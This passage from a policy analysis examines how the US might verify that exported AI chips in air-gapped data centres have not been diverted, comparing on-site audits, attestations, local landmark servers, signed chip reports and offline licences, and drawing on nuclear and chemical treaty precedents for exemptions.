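
Commerce must also give congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. An ally that keeps the size of its cluster secret would not want to appear in that analysis. Unless Congress adds a separate provision exempting particular sites, Commerce will have to rely on its power to vary the method.

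### The objection that the bill assumes a connection

Opponents have raised two separate objections to the bill. Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other members of an industry group described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. TechNet argues that a tracking rule assumes an internet connection that many data centres lack.

Supporters of the bill now have a stronger case that tracking is feasible on connected chips. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia has since begun requiring some customers to use a tracking tool. But even improved pinging can't reach a network with no outside link, so the complaint about air gaps remains.

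The better reply to that complaint is that the June text lets an air-gapped owner use an audit or another approved method, so the bill doesn't force anyone to open a closed network. The objection was much stronger against the May 2025 bill, which specified location verification. The remaining objection to the June text is about cost and access, since somebody has to pay for visits and some governments won't let visitors in.

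Owners of closed sites could also cite the text's statement that it doesn't direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. If Commerce insisted on a ping from a classified site, the owner could argue that opening the network would do that. The argument might fail, because the wording covers the chip's security and doesn't mention the network around it.

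The same list includes "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so the bill doesn't direct Commerce to adopt the region locking that IAPS describes. This gives an allied ministry some assurance that a missed check under this law won't shut down its cluster. But the bill leaves Commerce's other export control powers untouched, and Commerce could conceivably use them to set a stricter condition in an individual licence.

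The bill doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Owners therefore don't have to replace chips, but a ping-based check has to rely on the key protection that chips already have. CNAS warns that an attacker with physical access can defeat that protection on current Nvidia hardware, which makes audits more valuable, even at sites that could answer a ping.

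### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as are in one of Meta's largest training clusters.

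According to Exame, Bloomberg reported an earlier and narrower step on 6 November, a requirement that cloud companies in Southeast Asia join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. That status brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that the scheme was otherwise voluntary, and that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

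The November announcement doesn't cover most of the offline owners relevant here, because neither a defence ministry that buys its own servers nor a factory is a neocloud. A US-headquartered cloud company with data centres abroad also seems to be outside the requirement, although Nvidia's phrase could refer to where the company is based or where it operates. The requirement would affect a closed site if a European or Asian neocloud built an isolated room for a government customer. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise those who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

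Fleet Intelligence normally needs a connection because it relies on an agent, a small program that customers install on each server, to stream measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. NVIDIA (2026) has published the agent's code so that customers can audit it. Exame cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate a chip's country from the time its messages took to reach Nvidia's servers. The ping-based check uses the same principle.

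NVIDIA's *Usage*, the guide to the agent's commands, describes an offline mode for machines without network access. In this mode, the agent collects data for a chosen period and writes it to CSV or JSON files in a local folder. Both formats are plain text, so the files might pass a classification review like Livermore's. An operator could carry them out and give them to an auditor along with a list of serial numbers.

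Those files are weak evidence of location. No outside party has timed a reply from the chip, and the guide doesn't present the files as proof of where the machine is. They are also plain text, which is easy to edit, so an auditor would need a separate reason to trust them. Enrolling a machine in the full service requires an exchange with an online server, which a sealed site can't make. A neocloud with an isolated room could therefore run the offline mode and still not be enrolled.

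The tool can also verify a chip's integrity cryptographically, and NVIDIA lists its Attestation SDK among the software components the agent uses. The guide's instructions for offline collection don't cover this check, so the files may not include its results.

An isolated cloud region could in principle run its own copy of the server software, so the agents could report over the private network. The guide already covers customers who switch an agent to a different server. Nvidia would have to supply the server software, and BIS would need someone with clearance to read the results.

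Fleet Intelligence can affect licensing even though it is voluntary. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt it if promising to do so helped customers win approval. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. If BIS starts to treat enrolment as a sign of good faith, applicants with closed networks will look riskier than they are because they can't enrol. BIS should have an equivalent ready for them.

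### Foster's plan for operating licences

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster also wanted a stricter approach, with rules to track exported chips and to stop a chip from starting up unless it had a proper licence under the export controls. A chip's owner would then need valid permission to use it as well as to buy it.

The June text weighs against this plan, because a chip that won't start without a licence has something much like a kill switch. Making operating licences mandatory would require either a separate law or a use of Commerce's existing powers that companies would probably challenge.

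For an offline cluster, the effect would depend on how the licence reached the chip. If the chip had to fetch it over the internet, every air-gapped site abroad would stop working. If staff could carry in a licence file, a sealed site could comply much as it already renews Nvidia's software licences. The US government would still decide whether to issue the next file, and allied ministries would have good reason to resist that control.

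## Checking an offline cluster's chips without an internet ping

Foster's operating licences are one of several ways to control chips that landmark servers cannot reach over the internet. An inspector can also visit the site, the owner can sign a statement, or the chips can produce signed statements that staff carry out of the site. The June text lists audits and written attestations, and Commerce could approve other methods under the text's fourth category. Which methods it should approve for a closed site depends on what each can show there.

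*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods for checking exported chips in general on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all fall short on security. His team recommends that BIS start by accepting any method that meets all four. Taken literally, that would leave physical inspection as the only option for an air-gapped site.

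The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million cost scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That is a good reason to ping connected chips, but it doesn't apply to a sealed site, where pings find nothing.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is more willing to combine imperfect methods. In its guide to checks that BIS could introduce within about a year, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could beat it. Avellar suggests using ping timings as a first alert, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. An offline site can't answer internet pings, so it needs a first alert that works inside the building.

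### On-site audits

An audit should start from a list of the serial numbers that exporters reported sending to the site. The inspector draws some at random and asks staff to produce those chips. Sampling from the racks instead would not reveal missing chips, because the inspector could only pick chips that are there.

Suppose the list has *N* chips, of which *d* are missing, and the inspector checks *n*. The probability of drawing at least one missing chip is

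*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that every chip drawn is still on site. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the shortfall.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 298 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 294 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 29 |
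| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | About 2,590 |
| 1,900 | 19 (1%) | 276 |
| 1,900 | 95 (5%) | 58 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A rule requiring inspectors to check 3% of the chips would work at a site with 10,000 chips, where they would check 300. At a site with 1,900 chips, they would check only 57 and would catch a 1% shortfall less than half the time. The rule should instead specify the shortfall BIS wants to catch and use the formula to set the sample size.

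Reading every chip in a few servers saves time, but it can miss chips that were removed as whole servers. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, eight to a server, and 12 complete servers are missing. Opening 37 of the 1,250 servers would check 296 chips but give only about a 30% chance of noticing. The inspector would need to open about 275 servers for a good chance of noticing. Randomly drawing 294 individual chips works nearly as well, because those chips would be spread over about 265 servers.

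The inspector also has to rule out replica servers like those described in *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security institute BISI. Serial number labels offer little protection against them. A better test is to have each sampled chip sign a fresh random value, since a replica doesn't have the chip's private key. At a classified site, the laptop that verifies the signatures probably couldn't leave again, so the audit budget should cover leaving one behind. Spare chips have to be installed in a working server before they can sign.

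A successful audit shows that the chips were probably there that day. That conclusion depends on the inspector being honest, the list being accurate and the chips' keys being secret. The visit also has to come at short notice, or the owner could borrow chips to fill the gaps. At an old site the list is the weakest of these conditions, because a quarter of its serial numbers might belong to boards that staff have shredded. An inspector who checked 58 serial numbers drawn at random would then find about 14 or 15 chips missing, and couldn't tell whether they had been shredded or stolen.

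No files have to leave the site, but the inspector will leave with some idea of how large the cluster is and what it contains. Governments have argued over this kind of trade-off before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes each number as a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept, since the visits provided assurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections. An allied ministry would be a friendlier host than the Soviet Union, but BIS should still expect to bargain over the number of visits. The formula at least lets BIS calculate what it loses by giving up a visit.

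Inspections need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that they could begin immediately if inspectors can get into the data centres. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which proposes private auditors accredited by BIS, has the best public cost estimate. He calculates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months, at about $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit. Grunewald calls this cost an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. For a classified site, it looks more like a minimum because inspectors would need security clearance and escorts.

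### Written attestations

For a written attestation, an official at the site compares the chips on hand with the inventory and signs a statement that none is missing. A useful statement lists each chip's serial number and whether the chip is installed, spare, awaiting destruction or destroyed, because an inspector can't later test a bare assurance that all chips are accounted for.

The signature shows that a named person accepted responsibility for the claim. It is not physical evidence about the chips, so its reliability depends on the signer's honesty and the site's record-keeping. An American company that signs a false statement risks prosecution and the loss of its export business, a foreign ministry risks embarrassment, and a shell company has very little to lose. The same form is therefore much more reliable from some signers than from others, and BIS would be wrong to treat them all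 alike.

Resale weakens attestations further, because a company can truthfully report that it sold its chips and the buyer may never report anything. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. It would add the buyer to its records when a seller reported a sale, so it could notice if an attestation was missing.

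The list of serial numbers can leave the site as text, although its length reveals the size of the cluster. Compiling it takes staff time for an inventory, which a careful site does anyway. A false attestation can go unnoticed for years and usually comes to light only through outside evidence, such as an audit, an informant, or a seized shipment containing a chip with a listed serial number. Attestations therefore work best at sites that also expect an occasional visit.

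### Video inspections

In a remote inspection, an auditor on a live video call tells a staff member which rack to open and which label to show the camera. Avellar considers this less demanding than a visit but easier to stage, and warns that a cheat could generate the video with AI. Having the chip sign a random value during the call would show that someone can reach a genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the room on screen, because the signature could come from elsewhere over the same connection that carries the call.

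A live video call also breaks the air gap, so a secure site would have to record the tour and release the footage after a review. The auditor could then no longer choose the racks during the tour, which was the main protection against staging. Operators of classified buildings are generally reluctant to allow cameras at all.

Video is therefore a poor choice for a defence ministry. It may suit the factory in Malaysia with 32 accelerators on a closed network, where the owner can carry a phone to the rack and the footage reveals little. A refused request or a mismatched label is easy to spot, but a good forgery leaves no sign, which is presumably why CSET gave the method a lower security rating.

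Mail-in inspection, another method CSET rejected, presumably means sending chips to an inspector. That would not work for a site where failed boards are not allowed to leave the building.

### A landmark server inside the site

The timing check works on any network that carries messages both ways, including one that ends at the perimeter fence. The regulator, or a company it trusts, installs a landmark server in the building, and the server pings the chips as an internet landmark would. If a reply takes 0.1 milliseconds, then

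*d* ≤ 100 × 0.1 = 10 km

The real figure will be larger, because at such short distances the chip spends most of the time computing its signature. If signing takes an assumed 5 milliseconds, the limit grows to about 500 km. A regulator could subtract the signing time only if the manufacturer can guarantee that the chip never signs faster. This is unnecessary for a site in central France, because 500 km is nowhere near China and the June text only concerns whether a chip has reached China or another listed destination.

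On a truly isolated network, any valid reply must come from inside, however long it takes. Timing the replies guards against a hidden cable or radio link to chips elsewhere. It also gives the regulator some evidence that the network is as closed as the owner claims.

The weak point is the landmark's location. Unlike an internet landmark, which sits in a data centre that the regulator chose, this one sits in the building under inspection. If someone moved the server and the racks together to another country, the timings would stay the same. The check therefore proves only that the chips are near the landmark, and someone has to confirm the landmark's location separately. An inspector could bolt the server to the floor, apply numbered seals and photograph them. The server could also hold its signing key in a module that erases the key when anyone opens or moves the box. Inspectors would still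 have to come back to check the seals, but on one box instead of thousands of chips.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes a similar trade-off in its design for monitoring what AI chips are used for. No confidential data leaves the monitored building, even in encrypted form, but guards and inspectors have to make sure that the monitoring devices are wired in correctly. The devices can be ordinary equipment added to existing chips, and nobody has to examine the silicon in depth.

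In an isolated cloud region, the landmark can be in a different government building, which would make it much harder for an owner to move it along with the chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The site needs to release only a short result, such as the number of chips that replied. Diverted and broken chips both fail to reply, so an unexplained fall in the count is a reason to visit the site but does not by itself prove diversion. An internet landmark costs roughly $25,000 a year, and a classified site would also have to pay for cleared staff and for destroying the machine at the end of its life.

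Quantum position verification is a more ambitious physical method. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes an experiment by NIST physicists in Boulder, Colorado, with two trusted stations 195 metres apart in one building. The stations sent random instructions to the equipment between them, which had to measure one of a pair of entangled photons and answer in time. Copying the photon to share it with an accomplice would have disturbed it, so the check didn't rely on trusting the equipment. It did rely on trusting the stations' positions, so the method would have the same weak point as a local landmark. Scott Glancy, one of the physicists, puts practical use more than a decade away.

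### Signed chip reports that staff carry out

A site without a trusted landmark can still collect attestations from its chips and hand them over later. Google already uses the underlying technique to verify remotely that chips in its own data centres have not been compromised, according to CNAS, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of it for AI security on Nvidia's H100.

The verifier prepares a file with a different random value for each chip, and staff bring it in on a disk or through an inward one-way link. A program on the internal network passes each value to its chip. The chip returns a signed report containing the value, the chip's identity and measurements of its firmware, which are short numbers computed from the running code. Staff gather the reports and send them out on tape or through an outward data diode.

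The verifier then checks four things for each report. The signature must match the chip's certificate, which the manufacturer signed. The random value must be the one the verifier issued. The firmware measurements must match the reference values, which are the measurements that genuine firmware produces. The certificate must not be on the revocation list, the manufacturer's list of certificates it no longer trusts, for example because someone has extracted a key.

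The verifier has to send a new random value for each check. Otherwise, an owner could collect signed reports from all 1,900 chips on the day they arrived, ship the chips away and hand in copies for years. A signed answer to a new value shows that the chip had power at some point between the verifier sending the value and receiving the answer.

That interval is also the method's main limitation. If the file takes a day to go in and the replies take another day to come out, the chip could have been anywhere that messages can reach in two days. Its signature would look the same whether it was produced in Shenzhen or Paris. Carried reports therefore prove that the chips exist, work and run the expected firmware, but not where they are. Proving location requires an inspector in the room or a local landmark with a clock.

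The verifier can also do all the checking inside the site, using stored copies of the certificates, reference values and revocation list, so that only the result has to leave. But these copies go out of date. If staff bring in a new revocation list every 90 days, a certificate that the manufacturer revokes the day after a delivery will keep passing for nearly three months. With old reference values, a chip with newly patched firmware fails the comparison although nothing is wrong with it. Checking outside the site avoids both problems because the verifier there has the current versions.

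Signatures are awkward to release, however, because reviewers can't read them. A common type takes 192 characters as text, so 1,900 signatures would take about 365,000. The verifier could ask for a random sample of 58 chips, which would reduce the total to about 11,000 characters. A cautious site would still prefer to check the signatures on site and release one number.

The check depends on the chip's private key, which newer chips may protect better. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia planned to launch its location feature first on Blackwell, which has expanded attestation functions, and was looking at how to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. EXA1-HE uses Hopper chips, so a machine like it might support less attestation. The check mostly requires software and staff time. A missing report could mean a dead,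 idle or stolen chip, while an invalid one points to altered firmware, a withdrawn certificate or an outdated reference list.

### Offline licences

An offline licence limits how long a chip can run instead of checking where it is. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or BIS, signs a file that names a chip and allows it a certain amount of use. Staff carry the file into the site and load it. The chip verifies the signature, counts its use against the allowance, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

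James Petrie proposed a version in 2024 that manufacturers could add through a firmware update, without making new chips. For this to work, the chip has to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older versions without the check, and keep its running total in memory that the owner can't rewrite. A skilled attacker with physical access might still defeat these protections, but would have to do it chip by chip. Later proposals, some of them Petrie's, put the check in a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant case, which would need new hardware.

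A licence suits a closed site better than a ping. It only has to enter the site, so it needs no classification review and could even arrive through a data diode. It still works after a week in the security team's queue, while a ping has to come back within milliseconds. A chip that counts its own operating hours also doesn't depend on the owner's clock.

For a chip that runs continuously, a 90-day licence would allow 2,160 hours of use. If the next licence arrived late, a weapons simulation could stop halfway through. The site could keep one licence in reserve, but a diverted chip could then run for twice as long. Spare chips need licences too, though theirs would last because a chip in storage uses no hours.

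The licence doesn't prove where the chip is, because the owner could forward the file to wherever the chip went. But the issuer can set conditions for renewing it. In the Malaysian case, the shell company would have needed new licences for its 2,400 chips every 90 days, and BIS could have required a fresh inspection before issuing them. A buyer who disappeared after the first delivery could use the chips for only three months.

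Allied ministries would probably resist giving Washington that leverage, but the idea still has support in Congress. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster plans to introduce his licensing bill next year, and it would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. If the final bill includes that requirement, it should also specify how a chip that never connects can comply.

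### What BIS has the staff to do

BIS can't carry out many of these checks itself. Grunewald reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls, and that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The inspection rate he proposes would require 840 visits a year per million chips, more than half of BIS's current total. According to Avellar, the administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but even that wouldn't fully close its resource gap.

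The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act gives little information about checking offline clusters. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, expects the work to need 10 more full-time staff at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million over 2026 to 2031. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists their tasks as finishing the regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and writing reports to Congress, but not visiting data centres. The estimate assumes that exporters supply the security mechanisms. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, likewise says that companies rather than the government would prove where their chips are, and presents audits as the option that protects air-gapped data centres.

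The staff estimate dates from May 2026, before the November rule on exports to Malaysia and four other countries gave BIS more licences to process. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates and requires licences worldwide for data centres that supply more than a certain amount of remote computing to Chinese-owned companies. The ten extra employees may be busy with licences before they get to audits.

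Private auditors would do most of the work, but BIS would have to supervise them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that running it would take 6 to 14. That could more than double the increase in CBO's estimate. He argues that BIS has relevant experience from its Validated End-User programme, where it vetted companies, read their reports and arranged site visits. The November rule abolished the data-centre branch of that programme, so BIS would need to rebuild its procedures for AI sites.

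Closed government sites would account for a small share of inspections. If 30 foreign governments each had one closed cluster and received two visits a year, the 60 visits would equal 4% of BIS's current checks and cost $180,000 at Grunewald's price, or $1.8 million at ten times that. The number of sites is an assumption, but the share would still be small if there were several times as many. A hundred small commercial systems would need more visits than the 30 government clusters, for far fewer chips. Gaining access to the closed sites is the harder problem, because no accreditation system for auditors exists yet and a defence ministry may be no more willing to admit a private auditor than a BIS officer.

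### The methods side by side

| Method | What it shows | What has to be trusted | What leaves the site | Cost | How a diversion would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Chips present on the day, with a known probability | Inspector, registry, chip keys | What the inspector saw | About $3,000 a visit; more at secret sites | Sampled chips missing |
| Written attestation | A named official vouches for the chips | Signer and inventory | List of serial numbers | Staff time | Usually not at all without outside evidence |
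| Video inspection | Pictures of matching labels | Camera operator and video feed | Video | Less than a visit | Refusal or mismatch; a good fake passes |
| Landmark inside the site | Chips close to the landmark | Landmark's position, seals, chip keys | One count | A server, plus cleared staff | Count falls |
| Chip reports carried out | Chips exist, have power and run known firmware | Chip keys | Signatures, or one count | Software and staff time | Reports missing or invalid; nothing if a diverted chip signs elsewhere |
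| Offline licence | Nothing about location; limits running time | Firmware, chip keys, the issuer | A renewal request | Firmware work and regular deliveries | No renewal request, and the chip slows or stops |

### One closed cluster over a year

Suppose an allied ministry has 1,900 accelerators, four to a server, on a network with no outside link. Commerce agrees to accept a mix of methods and wants to detect a loss of 5%, which is 95 chips or about 24 servers.

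Before the cluster goes offline, an ordinary landmark server on the internet pings every chip, which gives BIS a list of the chip identities in that building. An inspector then installs a sealed landmark server in the machine room. It challenges every chip each night, and once a month the ministry sends out a line of text stating how many replied.

Two inspectors visit twice a year, on dates that the ministry learns a few days in advance. They check 55 servers drawn from the list of 475, which gives them a 95% chance of noticing if 24 are missing. If each server takes ten minutes, the work takes each inspector about four and a half hours. They also examine the landmark's seals and read the serial numbers of dead boards kept in a locked room, about 48 per visit if 5% of the chips fail each year. The ministry can then shred the boards.

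Suppose the January count is 1,880 and the February count is 1,792. Normal failures would account for about eight chips a month, so a fall of 88 needs an explanation. The ministry replies that a cooling fault has shut down 22 servers. That may well be true, and BIS can bring the next visit forward or have the inspectors go to those 22 servers first.

If an insider removed the chips and also tampered with the landmark, the monthly count would stay at 1,880 and would not alert BIS to the loss. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding it at the next visit, up to six months later. If only five servers disappeared, they would have about a 46% chance of noticing in one visit and about 71% over two, unless the nightly count revealed the loss.

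At Grunewald's price, the two visits cost $6,000 a year. His figures imply about $50,000 per chip, which makes the cluster worth about $95 million. Even if clearances and escorts made each visit ten times as expensive, the audits would cost about 0.06% of that a year. The ministry is more likely to object to the inspectors than to the expense, and would probably refuse an offline licence outright. For the factory in Malaysia, a $3,000 visit costs nearly $100 for each of its 32 chips, so its owner might accept a licence every 90 days in exchange for fewer visits.

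## Writing an exemption or a substitute check for secret sites

BIS can use a sealed landmark or a half-yearly visit only if a rule requires the site to accept it. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts no one, but it lets Commerce vary the method by region and party, so the regulations will set the terms for secret sites. Commerce could exempt the site, exempt the owner, require a substitute check, or refuse exports to any site that nobody can check. Negotiators of nuclear and chemical treaties faced the same conflict between secrecy and inspection, and a chip rule could use some of the treaties' wording.

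### Exempting the site

A site exemption would remove all tracking requirements for chips in a certified air-gapped building. No lawful owner, from an intelligence agency to a factory with one closed rack, would have to let in an inspector or disclose how many chips it has. BIS would save the cost of visits. The June text probably doesn't let Commerce grant such an exemption, so Congress would have to add a clause.

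The certificate would cover a building, but the chips inside could be moved. An owner could sell half of them after certification without BIS noticing, because the site would send no tracking data before or after the sale. The exemption would also give companies a reason to disconnect. A company that disliked tracking could unplug its cluster for the certification visit and reconnect it a week later. Without a limit on the number of chips, one certificate could cover any quantity of later deliveries.

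The best-known exemption for secret military work applies to nuclear material rather than to buildings. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons place their nuclear material under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Paragraph 14 of the agency's early-1970s model agreement, INFCIRC/153, deals with material for military uses that the treaty allows, chiefly submarine reactors.

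A country that uses paragraph 14 has to tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that the use won't break an earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material won't go into nuclear weapons while safeguards are off. The country and the agency agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the exemption. The country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent covers matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, but doesn't involve approving the military activity or learning classified details about it.

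No country had completed such an arrangement by late 2025. In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to open negotiations on one for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to acquire through its AUKUS pact with the United States and the United Kingdom. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. The reactors are to arrive as welded units with enough fuel for the submarine's whole life, and removing the fuel would disable the vessel.

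Brazil is developing its own submarine and fuel. Its safeguards come from an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. Article 13, the equivalent clause in that agreement, provides for special procedures while the material is used for propulsion. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022. Accounting for the uranium is harder in Brazil's case because it passes through several Brazilian plants before reaching the vessel.

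A chip exemption could copy much of paragraph 14. The ministry would give notice in advance, make a promise about how the chips will be used, and declare a total, but it would not have to explain what it computes. The exemption would end automatically when the chips leave the declared activity.

Chips have no equivalent of Australia's welded reactors. A reactor is one large object with no private buyers, whereas a cluster of 2,000 chips is about 250 servers, which would fit in a few lorries and would each work in another data centre. Uranium must also go through specialised plants before it can be used in a weapon, which gives inspectors further chances to notice a loss, while a diverted chip needs little more than power and cooling. One advantage of chips is that each has a serial number and a private key, so inspectors can confirm that a chip coming out of an exempt site is the one on the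 list.

### Exempting the owner

BIS could instead exempt certain owners, such as allied defence ministries, from checks wherever they keep their chips. This would benefit the ministries and their suppliers, and BIS could send its few inspectors to riskier buyers.

BIS already gives some classes of owner easier licensing terms, though it did not write these exceptions for air-gapped sites. Under its November 2026 rule, buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence for chips sent to Malaysia and the four other countries it added for diversion risk, but the exporter must report the transactions every month, according to the law firm Katten's client note *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight report that the rule's new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates has an exception for transactions that involve only certain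 preapproved entities.

Trusting a site's owner isn't enough to rule out diversion. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) noted that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the buyer is a validated entity in an allied country with strong export controls. An honest ministry can still have a dishonest contractor installing its servers or a dishonest official disposing of its surplus. A front company can also claim to be buying for a ministry. BIS can guard against such fronts by confirming each order with the ministry through its embassy, using contact details that didn't come from the reseller.

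An owner exemption also creates diplomatic problems, because every friendly government left off the list will ask why. Adding governments to avoid offence would weaken the rule, and removing one later would cause a public quarrel.

### The programme that approved data centres in advance

The Data Center Validated End User programme, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2024, was the closest thing to an owner exemption with conditions. The older Validated End User scheme let approved companies in China and India receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) extended the idea to data centres in other countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. BIS expected about ten applications.

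Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security, network design, supply chain and staff vetting, and list their current and potential customers. A committee of several US departments then weighed each applicant's compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. The committee also considered whether the host country had given the US government assurances about safe use, so an applicant's own government had to take part.

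Approved owners had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Twice a year they had to report to BIS, as appropriate:

- their current inventory of the items received
- when each item arrived and who received it
- how they were using the computing power
- who their customers were and what use each made of it

They could move chips within the country only to another of their own approved sites, and any re-export needed separate permission. BIS could suspend or revoke the status at any time.

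A secret site could have met some of these terms by reporting its inventory and receipt dates, and a site that serves one ministry would have only one customer to list. But a description of how it uses its computing power would probably be classified. The 2024 text allowed some flexibility, since it called for the information "as appropriate" and excused the customer list in exceptional circumstances.

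BIS published a list of the approved companies, and the entries for the older scheme include street addresses, so a defence cluster would need a confidential annex. The host government's assurance would also add little when that government owns the cluster, since one ministry would be vouching for another, or for itself.

The programme no longer exists. The January 2025 diffusion rule, which set worldwide limits on AI chip exports, kept it in amended form. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule and would rescind it. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, pointed out in February that the text was still in the regulations. The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed the data-centre programme along with the rest. An allied ministry can no longer apply under the programme,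 but anyone drafting a rule can reuse its 2024 wording.

An ally that wants something similar may also have to persuade more than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with directing the work on the November rule and writing its text.

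### Requiring a substitute check

Under a substitute check, the site stays offline but the owner must provide evidence another way, such as through an audit, a landmark inside the building or signed reports that staff carry out of the building. BIS gets evidence it would lose under an exemption, and the honest owner keeps the network closed. A smuggler gains much less by claiming to run a secret site, because the claim leads to an inspection. The arrangement requires cleared inspectors, staff time and a separate negotiation with each ally. An owner could abuse it by delaying visits or insisting on the weakest substitute, usually a signed statement.

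The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed text on inspecting a place that its host wants to keep secret. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another member state. The convention's Verification Annex then gives the host a right to "managed access", meaning measures that protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers
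- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronic systems
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a number or percentage of buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

A host that uses these rights to cover something or refuse full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has nothing to do with a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty is the most useful idea for a chip rule. A ministry could refuse any particular method on security grounds, but it would then have to offer another way to establish the same fact.

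Managed access should be easier for chips than for chemicals. An inspector needs one open server and a signed reply to confirm a chip's identity, so the host can cover the other racks, blank the screens and hide the labels on storage. Random selection works the same way for chips as for chemicals.

The convention's timetable is too slow for chips. The host may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. That delay is tolerable for chemical weapons because production leaves residues that samples can reveal days later, but an owner who has removed a server can put a borrowed one in its place before the inspectors enter. The convention partly makes up for the delay by requiring the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. A chip rule should shorten the wait to a day or less, or have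 the landmark inside the site count the chips as soon as BIS gives notice.

No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025, so the rules had been tried only in exercises, and there is little evidence of how a determined host would behave. An agreement on chips should therefore schedule visits from the start. If visits happen only when BIS is suspicious, each request will amount to accusing an ally, and officials may prefer never to make one.

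### Refusing to export

The fourth option is to sell no advanced chips to sites that can't answer a ping. It needs no inspectors and leaves smugglers no exemption to claim. It would help foreign chip makers and hurt allied ministries, the US companies that supply them, and the United States itself if it wants those allies to run their classified work on American hardware.

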